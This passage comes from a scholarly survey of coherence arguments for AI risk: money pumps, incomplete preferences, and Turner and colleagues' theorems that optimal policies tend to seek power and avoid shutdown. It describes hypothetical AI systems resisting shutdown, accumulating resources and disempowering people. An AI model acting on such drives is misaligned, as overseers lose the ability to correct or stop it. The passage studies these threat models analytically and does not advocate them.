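The rule needs some changes. A commenter described an agent that turns down X for a better gamble, Y, and is unlucky. The trader then offers X−, slightly worse than X but much better than what the agent won. The rule forbids the agent from accepting X−, which seems absurd. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

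The agent needs a different rule to avoid missing gains. Suppose it can swap A for B and then B for A+, which is A with a little extra. The researcher John Wentworth proposed that agents with gaps in their preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer. As Thornley notes, such an agent will keep A when it could have had A+. But Thornley's own rule, read literally, also lets the agent keep A, since it hasn't previously turned down A+. The agent needs to compare whole plans and reject any plan whose result is worse than another's. If the results are certain and finite in number, and strict preferences are transitive, some plan will always pass this test, and carrying it out never means taking a worse option over a better one.

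### Can preferences compel the loss?

Gustafsson replies with an argument that would make the agent's loss unavoidable. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the agent has B, it can no longer get A, so having given up A can't make it irrational to take A−. But giving up A and ending with A− is irrational as a series of choices, and he holds that any irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice. The irrational choice must therefore have been giving up A. He infers that a rational agent always takes A rather than move on to a choice between A− and B. He uses this requirement to build a second pump, in which the agent must take the losing path, given its preferences.

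Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction. The prediction would need a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. A system that follows Thornley's rule takes those options into account, and it has a good reason to, since the rule protects it from the money pump. A commenter also found Gustafsson's requirement unintuitive, because an agent that might make a bad choice later doesn't have to avoid the situation. It can go ahead and then make a good choice.

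Dropping Completeness also weakens the case for Transitivity. In another exchange below the post, a commenter considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C. It would then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending with A and two cents less. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would expect this and take A at the start.

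The commenter then supposed that A costs a penny at the start. The agent will pay, since it expects to lose two cents otherwise. But if there were no later trades and both options were free, it would sometimes take C. So it seems to pay a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than another available option. He also said he had become less convinced that we should assume an AI will know its trades in advance. Without that assumption, the commenter's first pump seems to work, and we may have some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences after all.

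### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the title of Thornley's post. They use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property, which would include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. Thornley is happy for people to use the term as they like, but he argues that however they define it, either no such theorem exists or the theorem can't support the claim that agents that don't maximise expected utility risk pursuing dominated strategies.

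The same critic objected that hardly anyone believes the strong claim that every advanced AI will maximise expected utility, since a powerful system could have some trivial inconsistency that never matters. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a suitable rule for choosing wouldn't do so in any situation. His objection therefore differs from the familiar one that the situations in which an agent would follow a dominated strategy may never arise.

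Another critic asked whether Thornley had found anything more interesting than a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. The agent in his example can be arbitrarily powerful, and its preferences need only a gap between B and both A and A−.

A more substantial reply is that Completeness is reasonable to expect. One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem stupid. Others suggested a system that might need too much computation to work out a preference for every possible trade, one that might learn its values from people, who seem to have gaps themselves, or one that its developers might train to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. But one commenter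 expected an advanced system to think about the egg and the album until it found out which it valued more, at least when the stakes were high. This seems plausible for some gaps, but more thought closes a gap only if there is an answer to find, and the money-pump argument doesn't show that there always is.

Some commenters argued that Thornley's agent will come to look as if its preferences were complete. In their view, its actual preferences have gaps, but it remembers its past choices and acts consistently with them, so to an outsider it will seem to value equally the options it first chose between. Thornley thinks this claim is too strong. If the agent picks A over B, it must from then on act as if it preferred A to B−, a slightly worse version of B. It can still lack a preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better version of B. He accepts that after a wide enough variety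 of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but depending on the details this might take a very long time or never happen.

A related objection was that decision theory concerns only what an agent does, so gaps in its preferences are irrelevant. Thornley replied that the argument is supposed to let us predict that an agent will change its behaviour to avoid losses, which requires knowing what its preferences are about. Suppose an agent keeps paying to swap ice cream flavours in a circle. We can expect it to stop if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Once we specify what the preferences are about, we can also detect gaps in them from the agent's behaviour.

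The remaining disagreement is about how likely powerful agents are to maximise expected utility. One commenter suggested that expected utility maximisers may be a simple and natural subset of all agents, so that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. Thornley said that this could well be right. He mainly wanted to refute the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will probably come to do so later because of the threat of exploitation. His counterexample works well against that idea, because an agent that already avoids dominated strategies doesn't need to complete its preferences to avoid them. But as another commenter noted, following the rule that avoids them takes memory that the agent might put to better use, and an agent among predators can't always refuse their offers.

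### Bales's three objections

Bales examines the whole argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI roughly as cognitively capable as humans. He rejects three claims: that such systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires satisfying all the axioms, and that we could make useful predictions if we knew that they maximised expected utility.

Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and that this will probably make the systems less exploitable. But he doubts that it will make them completely immune, because some successful institutions are exploitable. Suppose three board members rank three proposals. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many company boards still decide by majority vote, even though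 companies face fierce competition. Presumably these cycles do little harm in practice, or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

He thinks immunity to exploitation is less valuable than it appears. A weakness harms an agent only if others know about it, want to exploit it and can. Even an agent that satisfies every axiom can be defrauded, threatened or exploited by better-informed investors, and these are the usual ways people take advantage of one another.

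Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort spent on making preferences consistent could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Deciding exactly as expected utility theory prescribes is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. An AI that designs its successor may also prefer not to give it consistent preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it gives the successor a preference for A over C, the successor will spend money to get A instead of C, which the original AI regards as paying for something worse. Bales concludes that these drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits, but allows that competitive pressure may push systems towards something closer to expected utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

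Bales objects to the claim that only expected utility maximisers escape exploitation, but his objection concerns Continuity, not Completeness. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for Completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to model how an AI behaves and not how it decides. But he finds no money pump for Continuity that ends in a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. That may be strange, but the agent gets something for its penny each time. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering. It would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of this, and he doesn't think it would be easy to take advantage of.

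One could drop Continuity and accept a looser model of the agent, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Bales thinks the second option is worth taking seriously. Either way, the argument no longer shows that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses.

Finally, Bales rejects the claim about prediction because any behaviour fits some utility function, which is also Shah's reason. In his example, the agent with the apple may prefer having a banana at the time of the first trade to having an apple at that time, and likewise for the other two trades. Its preferences are then not circular, and it got what it wanted for its three cents. We can call the trades a loss only if we assume that the agent cares which food it has but not when it has it.

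## What must be added to coherence before goal-directed behaviour follows?

Bales's agent paid three cents to get its own apple back. This was a loss only if the agent cared about which food it had and not about when it had it. Every coherence argument needs a similar assumption about what the agent's preferences are over. People usually assume outcome preferences, which depend only on what results and not on the actions or path that led there. Under that assumption, we can prove that some behaviour doesn't maximise anything of interest.

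### Counting only the final state

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) gives a proof of this kind. In their model, the current state of the world and the agent's action together determine the next state. The agent has no memory, so its action can depend only on the current state and the time. The process ends after a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has any value.

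Their example is an agent that could move to any state at any step but always stays where it is. In a building with three rooms, A, B and C, a robot like this would stay in whichever room it started in. For staying in A to be the best policy, A must be worth at least as much as the other rooms. The same must be true of B and C when the robot starts there, so always staying put is the best policy only if all three rooms are worth the same.

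The general proof works backwards from the end. A state at an earlier time is worth as much as the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(*S*, *t*) = the highest V(*S*′, *t* + 1) among the states *S*′ that the agent can reach from *S* in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B from each of two places, and moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, V(A) must be at least as high as V(B) and V(B) at least as high as V(A), so the final states the policy leads to from A and from B are worth the same. In longer cycles of choices the values must also be equal, so the delivery robot that chose room A over B, B over C and C over A is optimal only if the three rooms are worth the same.

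If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. If they don't, the final states fall into groups, and some ranking of the groups makes the policy optimal.

Shah's construction, which scores 1 for each step that follows the policy, doesn't work here because the steps have no score. Wentworth and Lorell agree that any policy would be optimal for some rewards if we could freely choose rewards for the earlier steps. They compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but only certain fields can occur in a vacuum, away from the charges. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does while the things it cares about are still far in the future. They think that people who object that any behaviour maximises some utility function have mostly misunderstood this, but they exempt Shah,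 who was using the objection to make a different point.

The model contains no trades and no exploiters, so Bales's doubts about whether anyone would be around to exploit the agent don't affect it. But the theorem doesn't establish that an inconsistent agent loses anything by its own standards. Thornley's agent, for example, has no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Suppose on three separate occasions it takes the album rather than the egg, the egg minus a dollar rather than the album, and the egg rather than the egg minus a dollar. Only equal values fit all three choices, so the agent is inconsistent in the theorem's sense. Yet it never turned down anything it preferred to what it took. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence is about revealed preferences, which an observer can infer from an agent's choices, and that an agent has these whatever other preferences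 it may have. That clarifies what the theorem is about, but it doesn't give Thornley's agent a reason to change.

The result still holds approximately if the policy is slightly worse than optimal. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible, an inconsistent choice between A and B means that their values differ by at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell can also easily add chance events to the model. But the proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state of the world, and no real agent can. They expect the main lessons to carry over to that case but don't prove it.

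### Preferring some outcomes to others

Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, which is why the theorem makes an exception for equal values. So we must assume both that utility depends on outcomes and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. How much behaviour this rules out depends on how many ties we still allow. Suppose the robot makes a single move. A policy specifies where it goes from each of the three rooms, so there are 27 possible policies.

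| What utility may depend on | Policies that fit |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 27 |
| The final room, with any values | 27 |
| The final room, if at least two rooms differ in value | 21 |
| The final room, if no two rooms are equal in value | 3 |

If at least two rooms must differ in value, we exclude only the six policies under which each starting room leads to a different final room. Under every other policy, there is some room where the robot never ends up, and we can make that room worth 0 and the others worth 1. If we forbid ties altogether, the robot must always go to A, always go to B or always go to C. These policies look like the pursuit of a goal, but we got to them by assuming that the robot has a single favourite room.

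Staying put is one of the six excluded policies, although a cautious designer might well want a machine that leaves things as they are. Such a machine fails only if it was supposed to prefer some end states to others.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, had already pointed out that indifference makes any behaviour coherent, even when preferences concern only states of the world. He doubted that very advanced systems would be indifferent to most of what they do, so perhaps we can exclude preferences with too many ties, though we would have to decide how many is too many. A commenter replied that if we draw the values at random from a continuous range, the chance of any tie is zero. This would make it less arbitrary to ignore ties, if there were some reason to think that an AI gets its values in a similar way.

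### Do sensible goals concern only outcomes?

Ngo's main question was whether coherence can be a property of real-world behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe an agent's preferences at a single moment, over hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, whereas the prediction about advanced AI concerns what an observer will see over time as the agent acts on imperfect information. To connect the two, we have to decide what the agent's preferences range over. If they range over whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent, but limiting them to states of the world, regardless of what came before, rules out some reasonable goals.

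No theorem requires preferences to concern the state of the world at a single moment rather than how events unfold over time. For example, someone might want to write a book that will find at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment isn't enough to tell whether they have succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who think some acts are wrong in themselves care about how things come about as well as how they end, and that almost everyone thinks this way to some extent.

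Difficulties remain even if we accept the restriction to states. An agent acts on its beliefs, so an observer who can attribute any beliefs to it can make almost any action look sensible. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, which is why Dreier doubted that behaviour alone could reveal intransitive preferences. In Ngo's version, a traveller who has paid to go round in a circle comes home older and with memories of the trip. We ignore such differences when we judge people. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we conclude that your preferences are inconsistent, although accepting the second offer leaves you with both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. The axioms don't require an AI to ignore the same details.

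Ngo concluded that a claim about coherence is non-trivial only if it requires the agent to divide up outcomes roughly as people do, start from reasonable beliefs and not be indifferent to too much. None of these conditions is mathematical, so he preferred to give up on using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to use Shah's openly informal notion of goal-directedness instead. In a later note, he wrote that he was no longer confident that his two ways of defining preferences were useful, but he stood by the post's overall argument.

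One commenter tried to repair the argument by treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process, such as evolution or a training procedure, is likely to distinguish between them. No such process in our world is likely to distinguish between two random patterns of a robot's twitching, so both patterns count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank the one the robot follows above the other. Ngo replied that this relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments don't add much to such facts. The proposal still seems useful, because it shows that the missing assumption could come from facts about whatever shaped the agent.

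### Why outcomes would matter to the agent

Yudkowsky took this approach in a comment on Shah's post, years after it appeared. He thought Shah had missed how the argument works. Almost any training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, like the trades that cost the agent three cents. Evolution penalises them too, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. He considered it irrelevant that someone could invent a preference over histories that would justify going round in circles.

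A reply to Yudkowsky separates the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to a highly competent agent, it will seek things like resources and survival as means to them.

According to this reply, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts. Without part 1, the agent might want to avoid all planning and take random actions, and it could be arbitrarily competent at satisfying that desire. Yudkowsky's remark about training is a legitimate way to support part 1. Developers already train AI systems by reinforcement on tasks whose results a program can check. Others might support part 1 by appealing to competition between developers, or to the likelihood that somebody careless will build such a system. But each of these arguments has counter-arguments, and the commenter wants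 the debate to focus on them.

He illustrates the gap with a classroom of unruly teenagers playing a stock-market game. None of them cares about finishing with a lot of pretend money, but they all want the share prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 666. The usual reasoning about markets then fails, and nobody takes the many easy profits available. Another commenter answered that the teenagers who chase funny numbers will soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to players who trade consistently. A market therefore pushes towards coherence even if none of the players is interested in it, as long as they differ somewhat in how they trade.

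This answer is plausible for markets, because a trader with no money can't move prices. But it depends on some players happening to trade for profit, and on profit determining who has influence. If everyone in the class prefers funny numbers, nobody picks up the easy profits. For AI, one would likewise have to show that systems that use resources efficiently displace those that don't, and that this makes the survivors care about outcomes. That would be another way to support part 1. The classroom example's author replied similarly that whether advanced AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes is the question in dispute.

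The two commenters also disagreed about what "coherence argument" means. The defender of markets used it for a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's remark about training, and said that many of them entail goal-directed behaviour. In this sense, the present title of Shah's post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is either false or makes only the obvious point that some of them don't. The other commenter reserved the term for arguments that start from an agent satisfying its own preferences, whatever they are. To him, a forecast that developers will keep training systems on long tasks seemed a different kind of claim. He added that we can derive goal-directedness from coherence if we define coherence as effectively bringing about future outcomes, but that this derivation is partly circular.

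The narrower usage has some precedent in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, which describes such theorems as showing, roughly, that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if we can't view its behaviour as following one consistent ranking. On either usage, Yudkowsky's argument includes a prediction about how people will train AI, which mathematics can't establish.

### Outcomes among other concerns

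An agent could care about outcomes without caring only about outcomes. One researcher described an AI that wants you to end up with power. It might lock you up somewhere safe, collect as much power as it can and hand it over to you later. An AI that wants you to keep your power throughout can't do this, because the plan fails by its standards as soon as you are locked up. Both AIs care about the state of the world, but only the first cares solely about how things end.

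Some people expect preferences about distant outcomes to displace other preferences. One argument is that preferences about the world survive when an AI modifies or replaces itself, while preferences about its own conduct may disappear. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, but an AI with a rule against committing murder itself might build one without that rule. The researcher replied that the wish for you to keep your power throughout also survives, since it applies no matter who would be taking the power away. He thought that people may also have a notion of responsibility that covers what they build, so that if you build a robot to kill your friend, you have still been a bad friend.

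A rule can also fail without disappearing, because even an agent that sincerely follows it will look for plans that the rule happens to permit and that serve its other goals. The agent would see what we call loopholes as clever ways to get everything it wants. So adding a rule to an agent with ambitious goals may change its behaviour less than we hope.

Another commenter thinks coherence arguments don't need to assume that the agent cares about only one final moment. On this view, they also work if the agent cares about several moments or a long period, and they start to fail only when its preferences about its immediate actions are stronger than its preferences about what those actions lead to. Even then, we might model the agent as coherent whenever its immediate concerns leave the choice open. If this is right, a defender of the risk case has to argue for the missing premise that preferences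 about later outcomes will usually be stronger, at least in situations where the agent could seize power.

### An agent that reforms itself

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an agent could be coherent without being goal-directed, but argues that coherence can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. If every behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, that shows only that coherence doesn't reduce any behaviour's probability to zero, which is a very weak claim.

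Grace argues that behaviour an outside observer can rationalise isn't necessarily coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. This is her reply to the objection that coherence can't put pressure on anyone if everyone already counts as coherent. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, when you could have had the ordinary membership for $5.

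The program might have wanted to make exactly that series of deals. But suppose instead that it wants you to have a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares them. Then it is giving away money for nothing even though it prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to change.

Grace admits that it isn't obvious what an agent's preferences are, apart from its behaviour. She asks us to imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their quarrel eventually and drive off.

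She sees three ways in which pressure towards coherence could affect an AI. The AI might correct itself, the people or processes that produce it might correct it, or more coherent systems might win in competition with less coherent ones. She works out only the case of self-correction, and gives several hypotheses about where it would lead:

- An agent that reforms itself will mostly end up like its old self but with less inner conflict. If it was willing to pay anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin.
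- Coherent strategies waste less, so they push harder in one direction. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its effort undoing what it has just done.
- Reform will therefore usually make an agent more goal-directed, and will rarely turn it into something like Shah's twitching robot. An AI that has preferences at all probably starts by caring about ordinary things, such as money or points or clicks.

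The claim about waste is convincing where an agent works against itself, but an agent can stop wasting things without becoming a utility maximiser. The creature with the red and blue balls might give fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade the red one back for ten. A fixed exchange rate of twelve would prevent this loss. The creature could also prevent it by following Thornley's rule of never taking something worse than an option it has turned down, and it would still have no exact exchange rate. A commenter on Grace's post similarly suggested that full coherence sounds like it takes a lot of resources, so an agent may prefer a simpler fix for the particular mistake it keeps making.

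It is also unclear whether an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can only do so by going against one of those preferences. Bales raised this problem about an AI designing its successor. Grace concedes in a note that an incoherent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent, but assumes for the sake of argument that it does.

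Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still violate the axioms in Allais's choices. She notes that this may not tell us much about machines, since computers have quickly done things that took our species as long. Some preferences face no internal pressure to change, because an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays is still coherent. But if you refuse to buy a red ball for $13 and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together, which gives you a reason to change the AI.

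### Where the first goal comes from

Shah replied that Grace was defending a claim he hadn't attacked. He thinks her argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple. But then we are assuming goal-directedness and working out what follows from it.

In the exchange that followed, Grace distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly. An agent has goals weakly if it has some drive towards something at least some of the time, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The full argument then runs as follows:

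1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will have goals weakly.
3. Anything that has goals weakly has reason to reform itself until it has them strongly.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligent machines that have goals strongly.

Grace's post is about step 3. Shah mainly disputed that step 2 follows from intelligence by logic alone, and he regards it as a relatively weak point in the case for AI risk. He thinks people are probably right, on balance, to assume step 2, but that whether it holds depends on how the system works. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions by applying stored rules) would care about anything, and said the question was at best open for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He and Grace ended up largely agreeing. In the summary Grace wrote for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, the pressure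 applies only to systems that start with some minimal level of goal-directedness.

They also agreed that the pressure probably vanishes in a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is in systems that have some. It might be considerable as soon as a system has any goals, or weak until the system is close to maximising something. A commenter on Shah's original post had guessed more boldly that the goal-directed part of an AI will tend to remove the other parts, and wondered whether anyone could prove how much goal-directedness is enough to start this process. An answer would matter a lot for the risk case, because a system with weak and local drives, like the thermostat, lacks most of the properties that Carlsmith's argument requires.

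Shah added that coherence in general didn't seem very relevant to whether a system takes over the world. He would rather ask whether an AI considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by some simple measure and carries out the highest-scoring plan. Such a system will give a high score to plans that disempower people if those plans improve the measure. By contrast, an AI that predicts a plan's consequences and explains them to us could be very useful without choosing and carrying out plans in this way, and its predictions could still be fully consistent.

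### Health points

Ngo's objection to Grace went further than Shah's. He thinks the argument lacks an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility, and that a better estimate of the probabilities wouldn't help until we have one. If we define an agent's utility function by its behaviour, every agent has one. Grace tries to avoid this by appealing to what is inside the agent, but she suggests that an internal preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. So Ngo questioned the meaning of the claim in step 3 rather than its truth. He said that he didn't know what it meant, and that he didn't think anyone else did either.

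He compares utility with the health points in computer games. A character loses points when it takes damage and dies when it has none left. We could prove theorems about such games, for instance that having more points is always better. Real people also die when they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points, or that a doctor should try to increase it.

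Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, liked the analogy but drew the opposite lesson. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding which patients to treat first would do best to assign everyone a number of health points, with similar injuries taking away a similar number from everyone. He thought this would be a great advance, even if the proof took the idea of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that such a number might help doctors set priorities, but said it would be no use to someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. In his view, people who want to know what goals an AI will have are in the same position as the liver's designer, and should study concepts, instincts and desires.

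Adam Shimi hoped to answer the objection by allowing only utility functions that make sense given what we know about how minds work. A function that only encodes one exact history wouldn't count as a goal. Ngo doubted this would work, since early AI researchers spent decades trying to translate people's concepts into formal language and failed badly.

Grace's example of the two cars shows how much Ngo's objection matters. We understand what it means for the second couple to be in conflict because each partner is a person, and we know how to find out what a person wants. To say that a single mind is in conflict, we have to identify its parts and what each of them wants. For a neural network, nobody has done this in advance. The pressure towards coherence is still real, since the assistant program wastes your money however we describe its insides. But the objection makes it hard to predict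 which way the program will change, and Grace's hypotheses are predictions of that kind.

### Capable agents without a single goal

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023), a post of self-described low-confidence speculation, argues that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent. It defines a strongly coherent system as one whose goals never change and whose decisions roughly maximise the expected value of a single utility function over states. If intelligence and the pressure to avoid waste led to the pursuit of one fixed goal, we might expect to see signs of this in humans, who are by far the most capable animals. DragonGod argues that we don't, and asks those who expect advanced AI to be strongly coherent to explain why they expect it.

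DragonGod favours shard theory, which holds that values are influences on decisions that arise in particular contexts and grow stronger when they lead to reward. The evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love probably spread because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people value friendship for its own sake. Selection for reproductive success thus produced creatures that care about many other things. On this view, a person who notices that she is wasting effort will arrange her concerns so that they interfere with each other less, rather than replace them all with a single function. DragonGod asked one critic whether he would take a pill that made him maximise a simple utility function.

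One utility function can give weight to friendship, food and music, so wanting many things isn't evidence against coherence. The objection to calling people coherent is that the weights change with the situation, and that no fixed set of them predicts what people do. A commenter on Grace's post added that our goals compete and we usually settle for a mixture that fully satisfies none of them. People sometimes pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences, as in obsession or drug addiction, but such behaviour has not come to dominate in intelligent animals.

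One person who replied to DragonGod thinks that goal-directedness is natural for the AI systems we will eventually build and compatible with shard theory. As an agent becomes more coherent, its drives interfere with each other less, and it will tend to resolve the conflicts it notices in what it cares about most. It won't want to become a utility maximiser in every respect, because that would go against its existing preferences. Somebody else answered DragonGod's follow-up question, *Is strong coherence anti-natural?*, by imagining a mind in which some parts cooperate while others work at cross purposes. Only the cooperating parts have steady effects, so they pull the whole mind towards coherence.

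Another critic thinks humans are a poor test, because we are the first species able to build an industrial civilisation and have had little time to adapt to it. The critic adds that the quickest way from a brain like ours to a strongly coherent agent may be for us to build one, and cites AlphaZero, a program that plays Go extremely well and without distraction. But AlphaZero plays a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas DragonGod was asking about systems that operate in the real world.

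The evidence from humans counts against the prediction that a capable agent will end up maximising a single fixed function, but it is much weaker evidence against the risk case, which doesn't depend on that prediction. People with shifting and conflicting values still make plans that take decades, and some of them seize power. DragonGod hesitates to call human behaviour goal-directed, because a collection of learned habits and a maximiser would behave very differently in extreme situations. That may be right, but an observer can often predict a politician's behaviour well, including in new situations, by asking what would best get the politician elected.

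Another reply was that agents with changeable values might still build maximisers, whether or not they became maximisers themselves. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable mind directly, and that the search processes we have to use instead, such as training, don't produce utility maximisers. The critic thought that someone determined enough could put any capable mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. This would be an inefficient design and, for most goals, a very bad idea. Whether anyone would build it depends on what people want from their machines and how careful they are, neither of which follows from the axioms of expected utility theory.

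## Do theorems about power-seeking complete the case for catastrophe?

If somebody does build such a loop around a capable mind, the danger seems to depend on its goal, which could be anything. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, we can predict a good deal without knowing the goal, because some means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. Like the robot sent to fetch coffee, a machine that makes paperclips or proves theorems has a reason to protect itself. Omohundro argued for such drives in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. Later writers often treat survival, money and information as forms of power, and argue that nearly every agent has a use for power.

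Some AI researchers reply that predicting power-seeking in AI reads human ambitions into machines that needn't share them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by proving what optimal policies usually look like.

### One room on the left, two on the right

Their model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

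Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. If it turns left, it enters room L. If it turns right, it reaches a landing with doors to rooms R1 and R2. It can't leave a room once it has entered, and it cares so much about the long run that only its final room matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms:

| L | R1 | R2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
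| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

The best room lies to the right in four of the six cases. Any other three distinct rewards would give the same count.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes left the better move, exchanging the rewards of L and R1 makes right the better move. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Within an orbit, at least as many reward functions favour action A as action B if the futures A leaves open include a copy of the futures B leaves open, where a copy is the same set with some states relabelled. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions. In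 the example, R1 is a copy of L, and R2 is an extra option. The argument works in every orbit, so it doesn't matter which reward function we start with.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state *s*, and E averages over the reward functions R it might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw each room's reward at random between 0 and 1, the robot's power in L is ½, the average of a single draw. On the landing it is ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws. So turning right seeks power in the formal sense and is also the best move under most reward functions.

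The result applies to shutdown because modellers usually represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. If L is the off state and there are a thousand rooms on the right, 1,000 of 1,001 orderings favour turning right. In Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost on the left can reach thousands of other situations by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's score.

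The result has limits even within the model. It concerns where the agent ends up, not how it gets there, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through it. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove this. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

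### An agent that already has a goal

The theorem assumes an agent that optimises a reward over states, so it can be evidence about what a goal-directed system would do, but not that a system is goal-directed. The swapping argument applies only to an agent whose behaviour changes when its rewards change. The lookup table for noughts and crosses makes the same moves whatever we reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

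Real systems are rarely optimal, but the argument may still apply to them. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended it to what they call retargetable decision-makers, which need only respond to a change of goal in the right way. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise their reward. That paper treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

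The vote also counts every rearrangement equally. If a designer gives L the highest reward nine times in ten, the robot will turn left nine times in ten, even though four of the six orderings favour turning right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

### Counting histories instead of rooms

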